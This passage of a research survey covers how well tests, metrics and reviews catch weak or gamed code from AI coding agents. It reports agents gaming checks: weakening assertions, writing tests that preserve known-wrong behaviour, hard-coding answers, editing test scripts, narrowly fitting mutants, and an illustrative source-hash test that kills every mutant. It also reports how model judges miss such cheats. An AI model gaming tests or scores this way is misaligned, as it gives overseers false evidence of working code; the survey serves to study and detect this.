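
### Removing whole function bodies

Extreme mutation testing, a variant that takes less computation, removes everything a function does instead of making many small changes. If the function returns nothing, the tool empties it. Otherwise, it makes the function return fixed values, such as an empty string and then "A". A function is "pseudo-tested" if the tests run it but still pass after every such change.

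With the two bare calls, `fee` is pseudo-tested, because no test fails if it always returns 0 or always returns 1. Checking this takes two mutants, whereas an ordinary tool could make dozens of small changes. Even without coding agents, tests often run code without checking what it does. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1% of the methods examined were pseudo-tested.

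*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) confirmed that pseudo-tested methods mostly have low scores in ordinary mutation testing too. But 63 of them scored 100%, because their ordinary mutants raised errors that any call would reveal. Removing a method's body seldom causes an error, so it can expose missing checks that an ordinary mutation score hides. The study also traced eight testing problems behind pseudo-tested methods: three weak checks, two missing checks, two checks in the wrong place and one missing input.

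The disadvantage of extreme mutation is that a function passes with only one useful assertion. If the only test of `fee` with an assertion is `assert fee(1, False, False) == 5`, the function is no longer pseudo-tested, but no test checks the surcharge, the express price or the discount. *Descartes* (2018), a tool for finding pseudo-tested methods, has the same limitation. Extreme mutation is therefore a good first filter for code that tests run without checking, with ordinary mutation testing as a second step for the functions that pass.

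### How agents' tests score

In the largest comparison of its kind, agents' tests killed more mutants than human-written tests did. For *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. They ran the tests against up to 120 mutants per project. They also replaced every function body with a stub that does nothing useful and counted the tests that still passed, which they call vacuous.

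| Who wrote the tests | Mutation score | Line coverage | Vacuous tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81.8% | 92.6% | 13.5% |
| Cursor | 77.6% | 91.3% | 12.3% |
| Codex | 72.4% | 87.3% | 8.1% |
| Human developers | 62.5% | 76.2% | 10.7% |

On average, agents wrote about the same share of vacuous tests as people. This fits Milanese and colleagues' finding that agents are no more likely than people to omit checks. However, a vacuous test can still check something. If a function should return `None` when it can't find a customer, a correct test for that case also passes on a stub that always returns `None`.

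The agents' advantage was smaller in larger projects, and on the largest ones Codex only matched the human tests. The comparison may also overstate the agents' advantage, because they could read and run the code before choosing expected values. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 separate runs by Codex and found that 11.1% ended with faulty expectations. In some, the agent recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but wrote a test to preserve it. In others, it weakened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property. Weakened assertions would tend to lower the mutation score, but tests that preserve the wrong behaviour would raise it.

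Agents do worse when they can't see the program. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), agents wrote tests for 165 command-line applications from a detailed specification. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke one requirement. The existing tests kill all the mutants, so a perfect score is possible. Claude Opus 5 did best. Its tests killed 55.5% of the mutants, although 96.1% of the tests passed on the correct program. GPT-6 Astra reached 50.1%, and the other four models stayed below 40%.

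Egashira and colleagues discarded every test that failed on the correct program before calculating these scores. A test that always fails would otherwise kill every mutant.

Some surviving mutants revealed weak checks. One application could write helper scripts for several command-line shells, and a mutant produced the script for the wrong shell. The test by Claude Opus 5 checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so the test still passed. More often, the agents tested the main behaviour but left out edge cases or combinations of inputs. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program to run barely changed its mutation score, from 37.7% to 38.1%, so an unclear specification wasn't the main problem.

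The 55.5% can't be compared directly with the 81.8% for Claude Code in the table, because a mutation score depends on which mutants are used. Pasternak and colleagues planted simple faults automatically, whereas most of the TestSuiteBench mutants make only one of the existing tests fail, so they are hard to catch by accident.

A high score also doesn't show how much an agent's tests add to a project. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined tests that agents added while solving tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repository issues. The tests killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants, but only 5.2% of the mutants had been missed by both the project's earlier tests in the same files and the benchmark's reference tests. The new tests did check something, but with the reference tests in place, most of the faults they caught would have been caught anyway.

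### Mutation scores of agent software

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied mutation testing to the existing tests of ten open-source systems that run agents. They concentrated on the code that handles a model's output, for instance by turning a reply into a command. On average, the tests ran 44.3% of the lines in this code and killed 33.6% of the mutants.

| System | Line coverage | Mutation score |
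|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 54.9% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| SWE-agent | 44.8% | 24.1% |
| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| PR-Agent | 27.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 3.6% |

Most of the low scores seem to come from code that no test reaches. If Browser Use's tests never run 72% of the lines, they can't kill the mutants on those lines, however good their assertions are. The gap between coverage and mutation score is wider for Kimi Code, SWE-agent and Aider, at about 19 to 22 percentage points. Their tests are more likely to run code without checking it well, although some of the surviving mutants may be equivalent to the original code.

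Xiong and colleagues also built a test generator for this kind of code. It raised coverage and mutation scores further than four existing generators did, and its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, compared with 2 for the best of the others. This is some evidence that tests with higher mutation scores catch more real bugs, but the higher coverage could also explain the difference.

### Mutants written by language models

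Traditional tools apply fixed rules, such as swapping plus and minus. A language model can instead insert a fault that resembles a particular kind of mistake. Meta uses this approach in its ACH system, which Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*.

ACH gives a model some code and a description of an earlier privacy bug, and the model plants a similar bug in the code. If the existing tests miss it, ACH has the model write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the version with the bug. In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes from products including WhatsApp and Instagram, and it produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded them, even though each one caught a planted bug that every existing test had missed.

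Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The study doesn't establish how many real bugs the accepted tests prevented.

A quarter of the generated mutants were trivially equivalent to the original code. A model that screened for equivalent mutants found only 47% of them by itself, but 96% when simple automatic checks ran first. Equivalent mutants do less harm in ACH than in a mutation score, because ACH produces no test for a mutant that no test can kill and wastes only some computing time.

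Showing a model the existing tests makes its mutants much better at finding gaps. Kiele and colleagues asked five models to plant a bug in small Python programs that the basic tests would miss, and used a much larger set of tests to confirm that each bug was real. The models succeeded in 87.7% of attempts on one benchmark and 79.1% on another when they could see the basic tests, compared with 12.2% and 23.0% when they couldn't. The rates for a traditional tool were 4.4% and 5.7%, mainly because many of its mutants were trivial or equivalent. However, mutants designed to escape a suite aren't a fair way to score it, since even a good suite would kill few of them.

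A model can also produce mutants that resemble real bugs more closely if it has seen similar bugs. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a system that gives a model relevant examples from 130,000 past bugs and trains it on mutants that behave like real faults. For 92.6% of 1,991 Java bugs, the tests that revealed the bug also caught the mutants SMART made for the same code, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method. About 10% of SMART's mutants still didn't compile.

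A model can also game the task of writing mutants. In TestSuiteBench, each mutant had to fail a chosen test. For a program that manages domain names, an agent wrote a mutant that failed only if the input contained exactly the three names in that test. Almost no independently written test would catch this mutant. Egashira and colleagues told the agent to change the program's logic instead and removed the remaining mutants of this kind.

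### When the mutation score becomes the target

Rewarding an agent for mutation score instead of coverage makes it harder to earn the reward with tests that check nothing. The two bare calls to `fee` earn the maximum reward under *ASTOR*'s coverage formula, but they would earn 0 if the reward were based on the six mutants.

Agents can also use surviving mutants as a list of missing tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeatedly gave a model the mutants that its tests had missed, and its tests reached mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of small Java problems. In Otterson's *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one model wrote tests for four Python programs, then added more in further rounds to kill the surviving mutants. The added tests killed an average of 78% of them (95% interval 59% to 94%). An enormous difference between two models in an earlier experiment by Otterson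 was mostly an error, caused by a limit on reply length that cut off the more verbose model's tests.

Developers have also started to use mutants in training. *MIST-RL* (2026) saves time by running each new test only against mutants that earlier tests haven't killed. *Ockhamareto* (2026) prepares the mutants once for each task, which cuts the time to calculate a reward from about 110 seconds to about 1 second. It also records which test killed each mutant first and favours short suites, so an agent gains little by adding near-copies of a test.

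None of these studies measured how often models game the mutation score. The easiest way to game it is to copy the program's current output into the tests. A model can kill many mutants this way without understanding what the program should do. Copying even the details that don't matter raises the score further but makes tests fail after harmless changes.

If the mutation tool edits the source file, an agent could even test the text of the program.

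```python
def test_source():
    source = inspect.getsource(fee)
    assert hash_of(source) == "9f2c..."
```

Here `hash_of` turns a text into a short fingerprint. Any edit changes the fingerprint, so this test would kill all six mutants, and equivalent ones too, without running `fee`. It would also fail after every legitimate edit. A reviewer would notice this at once, but a training procedure that uses only the score would not detect it.

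If a quality gate requires a score of 100%, an agent can't pass it honestly while equivalent mutants are counted. Excluding them is legitimate, but an agent could also label a mutant as equivalent when it is merely hard to kill. A reviewer can check the label by looking for an input on which the mutant and the original behave differently.

An evaluator can guard against tests fitted too closely to one set of mutants by measuring the finished tests with mutants from a different tool. Canedo cites work by Terragni and colleagues that already does this. A second tool would not expose expected values copied from faulty code, however, because both tools mutate the same code. To measure that kind of gaming, researchers could give agents a specification and faulty code, as suggested earlier, but ask only some of them for a high mutation score.

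## Does reviewing the change itself catch degraded code?

Reviewing a change can catch edits that leave every score intact, such as a deleted assertion. Language models caught such edits well on short contest problems but much less well in long coding sessions, and they accept more faulty code as the agents writing it get stronger. In one study, human maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, though they also rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

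### Three forms of differential review

Differential review means examining what a change added, removed or weakened. Suppose a shop raises its surcharge for heavy parcels from 8 to 9 and asks an agent to update `fee`. A test still expects the old price, so the agent edits both `fee` and the test.

```diff
     if weight > 10:
-        total += 8
+        total += 9

 def test_heavy_express():
-    assert fee(12, True, False) == 26
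+    fee(12, True, False)
```

The new code is correct, all the tests pass and coverage is the same as before, but the test no longer checks anything. The agent should have changed the expected price to 28. The totals don't show this because they describe the project after the change, not what the agent did.

A fixed rule can detect the lost assertion. Similar rules can detect new suppressions, coverage exclusions, skipped tests, deleted files and lower thresholds in a settings file. They take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can't determine whether the edit was justified. A language model that receives the task along with the change can also work out that the test should expect 28. A person deciding whether to merge may know relevant facts that are in neither the task nor the change, such as the shop's plan to move all its prices into a database next month.

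Rules work best against events that are rarely legitimate, as with Wynter's check for deleted files. A rule against new suppressions is harder to use because many suppressions are justified, as with *CodeCureAgent*. Rules also miss anything they don't list. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, for example, most cheating agents changed the program rather than the test file.

Some rules also run the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that runs the agent's new tests on the original code and requires them to fail. The edited test above would pass on the old version of `fee`, so the rule would reject it. The rule is weaker for new features. If the task were to write `fee` from scratch, a test that only calls `fee` and checks nothing would satisfy the rule, because it would crash on the original code, where the function doesn't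 exist.

Reviewing the change itself matters most when an agent writes the tests that decide whether it passes. In *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026), agents add features to a numerical library and pass only if both the library's existing tests and their own tests succeed. The benchmark therefore includes a separate audit for empty tests, weakened existing tests and patches that make no substantive change. The audit doesn't assess whether the new feature works.

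### Model judges, held-out tests and file checks

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating. The researchers gave 154 hard contest problems to Codex (running GPT-5), Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each agent had ten minutes per problem and worked in a folder with the visible tests and the script that ran them, which it could edit. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

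The held-out tests flagged any solution that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. The file check flagged any edit to the visible tests or the script, and any deletion. A model judge read the problem and the finished solution, but not the tests, and classified the solution as cheating, a heuristic or an honest attempt. A heuristic is a partial solution that happens to work for many of the tests. For example, one program solved small inputs by trying every possibility and printed 0 for all large ones.

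People then reviewed the flagged solutions, 27 problems in all, but only spot-checked the rest. A cheat that every detector missed would therefore count as honest work in the study.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, cheating was rare. Claude Code hard-coded answers three times, Codex did so once, and Gemini edited the test script once. Claude Code also submitted 30 heuristics, which Gabor and colleagues considered undesirable but did not count as cheating.

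The table covers Codex and Claude Code, the two agents for which the paper reports the judges' errors. The paper gives 12 real cases of cheating, but its other figures add up only if there were 11: four on problems with sound tests and seven on ambiguous problems. A flagged heuristic counts as a false alarm.

| Detector | Sound tests: cheats caught, of 4 | Sound tests: false alarms | Ambiguous tests: cheats caught, of 7 | Ambiguous tests: false alarms |
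|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Held-out tests | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| File check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best judges caught all four cheats on problems with sound tests and raised at most one false alarm in 286 other solutions. Held-out tests caught half of the cheats. With so few cases, though, even a judge that catches only 40% of cheats in the long run could plausibly have caught all four.

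The table also slightly understates how well the held-out tests did. The two cheats they missed were programs with a few hard-coded answers that failed the visible tests anyway, so the cheating had no benefit. Of the six false alarms, three were heuristics and three were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an edge case. A developer would want to know about all six. But three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every held-out test. These tests came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they often had the same gaps, whereas SpecBench's held-out tests deliberately combine features.

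The file check flagged nothing in the table because only Gemini touched the test files. It flagged six of Gemini's solutions. In five, Gemini had deleted the tests after passing them, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had edited the script, which Gabor and colleagues counted as cheating even though the submitted program was correct.

### Ambiguous tests

Nine of the problems had tests that rejected valid answers or required wrong ones. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition, but for one input the tests accepted only the pair 20250126 and 1. OpenAI describes a similar flaw in benchmarks built from real pull requests, where tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one particular change.

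Cheating was far more common on these problems. Codex cheated on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. It isn't always clear that they did anything wrong, since a program can solve the problem as written and also contain a special case for the one answer the tests accept.

The judges made most of their errors here. GPT-5 missed two cheats on problems with an incorrect test. It couldn't see the tests, so code written to match the test's incorrect answer looked like an honest mistake. Showing a judge the tests, or at least those the code seems to single out, might prevent this error.

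The agents and judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents may cheat less often or less obviously, and newer judges may read code better, so the error counts are a poor guide to current models.

### Newer tests of model judges

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) got much weaker results from newer judges. They tested the judges on 517 coding sessions, 268 with cheating and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them. The sessions averaged 26 messages and included 54 kinds of cheating, including gaming coverage and complexity thresholds.

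The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score reflects both missed cheats and false alarms, so it isn't the share of cheats caught, although the paper sometimes describes it that way. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest sessions, a judge that never reported cheating would score about 33%. The 63% score is less relevant to ordinary code review, where a reviewer usually sees only one version of a change.

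Missed cheats seem to have been a bigger problem than false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest session but missed much of the cheating, and the three best judges unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the honest sessions. Judges often treated a cheat as acceptable because the user had accepted the work or because the agent had disclosed its shortcut. They also classified some cheats as ordinary poor engineering.

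When judges did detect cheating, they were fairly good at identifying mechanical kinds, such as edited tests and coverage gaming, which is encouraging for software metrics. They were much worse at identifying kinds that depend on context, such as manipulating the code's style. But a model invented these cheats under instructions to keep them subtle, so real ones may be easier or harder to spot.

The length and complexity of the work probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. A contest solution fits in one file, and a reviewer can spot a hard-coded answer just by reading it. Gabor and colleagues note that the judges in *ImpossibleBench* also did worse on repository tasks than on contest problems. They cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on more complex tasks, in which the detector missed 16.7% of cheats and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs.

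A model that reads code without running it must also predict what the code will do. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) compared a judge's predictions of whether new tests would fail on known cheats with the results of running those tests. Over 168 pairs of tests and cheats, agreement was only moderate (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In one set-up, the judge credited the new tests with repairing seven tasks, but running them confirmed only one repair. A reviewer that can run the tests should therefore do so.

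### Code by stronger or similar models

A judge that works well on one version of an agent may do worse on the next. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three fixed judges assess patches by 35 versions of a simple coding agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then compared the judges' verdicts with the test results. The judges were more likely to accept a patch that failed the tests if it came from a more capable version, even among patches for the same task. The pattern was just as clear in a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, where the average rank correlation between capability and wrong acceptance was 0.94.

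These failed patches may not have been attempts at gaming, and Li's data don't show why the judges accepted them. The judges may have accepted them because a stronger agent's mistakes are subtler and the surrounding code looks more competent.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead a team. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct patches from both versions of an agent, but accepts 20% of faulty patches from the old version and 40% from the new one. If both versions solve 44% of their tasks, the judge will accept 51% of the old version's patches and 62% of the new one's. The agent will seem to have improved by 11 percentage points, even though it solves the same share of tasks as before.

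The usual way to correct for a judge's errors is

estimated success rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

where *q* is the share of all patches the judge accepts, *t* the share of correct patches it accepts and *f* the share of faulty patches it accepts. If the team measured *t* and *f* on the old version, the formula gives (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%, for the new one. The correction turns an imaginary improvement of 11 points into one of 16. In Li's data, reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of both versions' current work by other means.

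It is less clear whether a model is too lenient with code from a similar model. Li cites earlier studies in which language models favoured their own output or text they found predictable, but that preference doesn't show that a model would overlook tests it had weakened itself. In Gabor and colleagues' study, Codex was running GPT-5 and cheated on only one problem with sound tests. GPT-5 caught that cheat, but a single case is weak evidence.

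Claude Opus 4.5 performed poorly as a judge of sessions it had invented, perhaps because it is lenient toward its own work or because it is reluctant to accuse anyone. Deshpande and colleagues had no sessions by other models for comparison, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by having several models write code for the same tasks and then judge all of it, to see whether each model misses more of its own faults than of the others'.

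Choosing a reviewer model from a different company may help less than hoped. The three best judges in Deshpande and colleagues' study came from different companies, yet they gave the same verdict on 90.9% of sessions. They probably miss many of the same cheats, so a second model is not a fully independent check.

### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would refuse

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches by agents as they would real pull requests. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-benchVerified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

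That 68% measures how much maintainers' judgements vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even then, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed faulty behaviour. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer's rejection of a working patch for either reason isn't evidence of gaming, and the code may not even be poor if another maintainer would have accepted it.

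METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers not to expect new tests. But it was harsher in other ways, because the maintainers had no linter or test results of their own to consult, and the agents could not respond to feedback the way human contributors usually do. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

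FrontierCode tests newer models against similar standards. For its first version, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote criteria for what they would merge, and marked some as "blockers", which a change must meet. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same output either way, so a test of behaviour would pass. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there.

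Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code. When the benchmark launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%.

A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other solution's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, so these scores are not the percentage of changes a maintainer would merge. Since no solution can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's solutions passed every blocker. The blockers also include ordinary tests, so the scores alone don't show how many working solutions were unfit to merge. METR's study measures this more directly, but for older models.

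Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how the benchmark ranks models. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria but don't read each solution. Automatic tests and a language model apply the criteria, so grading on style depends on the model's judgment.

Human review also misses problems. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks often found overlooked edge cases. An agent found a security hole in one merged change, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

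### False alarms and reviewers' attention

If gaming is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 changes involve gaming, a detector with the error rates from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 will catch about 17 of them but also flag about 45 of the 980 honest changes. Someone will have to check every flagged change, and nearly three out of four will be false alarms.

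In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied how developers responded to 54,713 review comments by three AI tools in 341 popular Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Marking a comment as resolved closes the discussion, but it doesn't show that the comment was correct or that anyone changed the code.

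Unresolved comments are just as hard to interpret. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 had any reply, and for the other 93%, nobody can tell whether developers disagreed with the comment or never read it. The researchers read 470 of the comments that had replies. In 24% of these, the developer had accepted the advice without closing the discussion. In another 24%, the developer explained that the design was intentional, and in 14% the comment was wrong.

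Developers were also more likely to act on comments that included a ready-made code change, and less likely to act on long ones. The AI comments averaged about 790 characters, compared with 190 in an earlier dataset of review comments. Developers are therefore more likely to act on a short warning that points to the deleted assertion and suggests a replacement than on a long comment about test quality. The comment still has to be useful, and in Wynter's experiment, Copilot's comments barely improved the agents' repairs.

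Rejected pull requests reveal little about what human reviewers notice. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected requests, 545 by agents and 109 by people. They found no stated reason in 67.9% of them. Reviewers mentioned bugs or broken compatibility in only 1.1% of the agents' requests and 0.9% of the human ones. Eight of the agents' requests and none of the human ones were rejected because they were too large to review, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

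None of these studies measured whether reviewers become less careful as the number of changes and comments grows. Researchers could plant weakened tests in some pull requests and vary how many other AI comments each reviewer sees. If reviewers catch fewer weakened tests when they see more comments, a team would do better to show them only the most reliable warnings.

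## Do checks of what the code does catch what the metrics miss?

Semantic checks, which examine what code does, catch faults that coverage, lint and complexity scores miss. They work only if the expected results come from a source other than the code under test. When researchers strengthened the tests of a popular benchmark, the new tests rejected a fifth of the agents' patches that the original tests had accepted. None of these checks detects poor structure in code that behaves correctly.

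The earlier example shows how the checks differ. `fee` breaks the shop's rules by doubling the price before it subtracts the member discount, so a member pays 23 instead of 20 for a heavy express parcel.

| Check | Source of the right answer | Does it reveal the wrong order? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The written requirements | Yes, if a test combines express delivery and membership |
| Property-based tests | A rule that every result must obey | Only if the rule is specific enough |
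| Metamorphic tests | A rule about how two results are related | Yes, with the rule that express delivery doubles the price |
| Comparing old and new versions | The old version | No, if the old version has the same mistake |
| Formal proof | A formal specification | Yes, if the specification determines the price |

### Tests written from the requirements

Someone who reads the shop's rules without seeing the code will work out a price of 20 and write a test that fails. But a suite that never combines express delivery with membership would miss the mistake, just as the visible tests in SpecBench missed features that failed when used together.

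Finding an input that triggers a fault is often easier than writing a test that expects the correct answer. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faulty Python programs written by five models, keeping only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could reveal. A model that could see the faulty code then wrote new tests, from which the researchers selected suites with the highest achievable coverage or mutation score. For 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the selection method, a suite contained an input on which the program gave a wrong answer. But the suites detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, mainly because their assertions expected the wrong answer.

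When the model saw only the inputs and the task description, not the code, its new assertions raised fault detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average and, in the best case, from 1% to 28.6%. The gain appeared only in suites selected by mutation score, which is puzzling because better assertions should help any suite. Some of the "faults" may be reasonable interpretations of the task, since half of the programs the researchers generated came from deliberately ambiguous or incomplete descriptions.

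### Checkers that don't share the builder's assumptions

If an agent assumes that the discount comes last, it will write code that returns 23 and a test that expects 23. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) argues that a checker should not share the builder's assumptions. A second agent gives little protection if it reads the first agent's code or notes before deciding the right answer. The paper proposes a verifier that first writes tests from the specification alone. After reading the code, the verifier may add tests but can't change the original ones.

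In an experiment to test the idea, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three small services five times from written specifications. The experiment measured how many of 46 planted faults different sets of tests caught.

| Author of the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| A fresh session of the same model, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| A fresh session, with the specification and the code | 93.7% |
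| A fresh session, first without and then with the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, first without and then with the code | 85.1% |

The two-step verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, and they tied on the other 34. In the payment service, for example, a customer who repeats a request with the same key should not pay twice, even after logging in again. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it. When a planted fault made the service lose the key at each login, all the builder's tests still passed, but the verifier sometimes caught the fault.

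The main argument for independence is that a builder's tests can share its misunderstanding of the task. The experiment didn't test this, because every program the builder finished was correct. The results support the narrower claim that a fresh session tests cases the builder missed. They don't show that a verifier from another company is useless, because Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as the same-model verifier.

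Independent tests also raised false alarms. If used as an automatic gate, the two-step verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. After the researchers fixed a bug in the experiment's test runner, 8 of these blocks remained. Only 0.7% of this verifier's tests were wrong, but a single wrong test can block a change. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open. Working from the specification helped expose such gaps, and the verifier asked questions that the builder never raised, such as whether an empty payment key is valid.

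### Rules that hold for many inputs

A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs instead of one expected value. For a program *f* and a rule *P*, it tests whether

*P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true for every valid input *x*

by trying a sample of inputs. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default and reduces any failing input to a simpler one.

Testing more inputs can't make up for a weak rule. `fee` never returns a negative price, so testing the rule "the price is never negative" would never reveal the wrong order. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses half the numbers would pass, so the test also has to check that the output contains the same numbers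 as the input.

A metamorphic test checks how the results of two calls are related, which is useful when nobody knows the exact answer for each input. For example, when express delivery doubles every price and discount, a test can check that the same order costs twice as much with express delivery as without it.

```python
@given(st.integers(1, 100), st.booleans())
def test_express_doubles(weight, member):
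    assert fee(weight, True, member) == 2 * fee(weight, False, member)
```

For a member's light parcel, `fee` returns 7 with express delivery and 2 without it. The test fails because 7 is not twice 2. The test combines both methods because Hypothesis generates the inputs and the assertion relates two results.

The test would miss a wrong base price, because that affects both sides equally. And if an agent takes the relation from the faulty code, that code can pass the test while the corrected code fails it. For example, the rule "membership always saves 3" is true of the faulty `fee` but not of the correct one, where a member saves 6 on an express parcel.

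*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property-based and ordinary tests written by Claude Sonnet 4. Each kind found 11 of 16 faults, and together they found 13. The property-based tests were better at finding slow code and unexpected inputs, while the ordinary tests were better at checking particular boundary values. The comparison is small, and the researchers first removed tests with wrong rules or wrong expected values, errors that a team relying on an agent might not notice. The faulty programs were a benchmark's reference solutions, not code written by a model.

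Tanaka and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues that used property-based tests to check programs as a model wrote them. The model solved 23% to 37% more problems on its first attempt than with ordinary test-driven methods.

Agents can also find real bugs this way in large programs. Naziri and colleagues had an agent write property-based tests for ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. In 78% of the tests, the agent took the rule it was checking from the documentation. Excluding bugs that other people had also reported, the researchers filed 136 reports. Maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3 and had not yet responded to the rest. Most of the bugs produced wrong results, which a search for crashes would miss.

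Such tests still need review. In an earlier evaluation of the same testing agent on Python packages, the agent's developers examined 50 of its more promising bug reports and judged that 28 described real bugs.

### Comparing old and new versions

If an edit should leave behaviour unchanged, a team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences. The comparison doesn't need written requirements, so it is a good check on an agent that splits a function to meet a complexity limit. It could also have caught the agent that satisfied NullAway by making a method raise an error instead of returning null.

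The comparison can't reveal an error that was already in the code. If both versions of `fee` apply the discount last, both return 23 and the check passes. If the agent corrects the order, the check reports a difference for every express parcel sent by a member, and someone has to recognise that the new price is right.

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a stricter version of this check for adding types to old JavaScript code. After every edit, the system compiles the code to plain JavaScript and compares the result with the compiled original. Type annotations and suppression comments don't change how the program runs, so the system alerts the agent to a possible change in behaviour if it finds any other difference. Unlike a comparison of test results, this method doesn't depend on choosing the right inputs, but it would also flag harmless changes to the code's structure.

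On two commercial codebases with 81,000 lines in total, the agents cleared all 633 type errors in 20 minutes without changing the compiled program. They did so partly by adding an average of 409 suppression comments. Pohle considers 383 of these necessary, because the errors were real bugs for a person to review or valid code that the agents couldn't type without changing what it did. The other 26 were avoidable, but comparing the compiled programs doesn't distinguish them from the necessary ones.

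### Comparing patches with a reference solution

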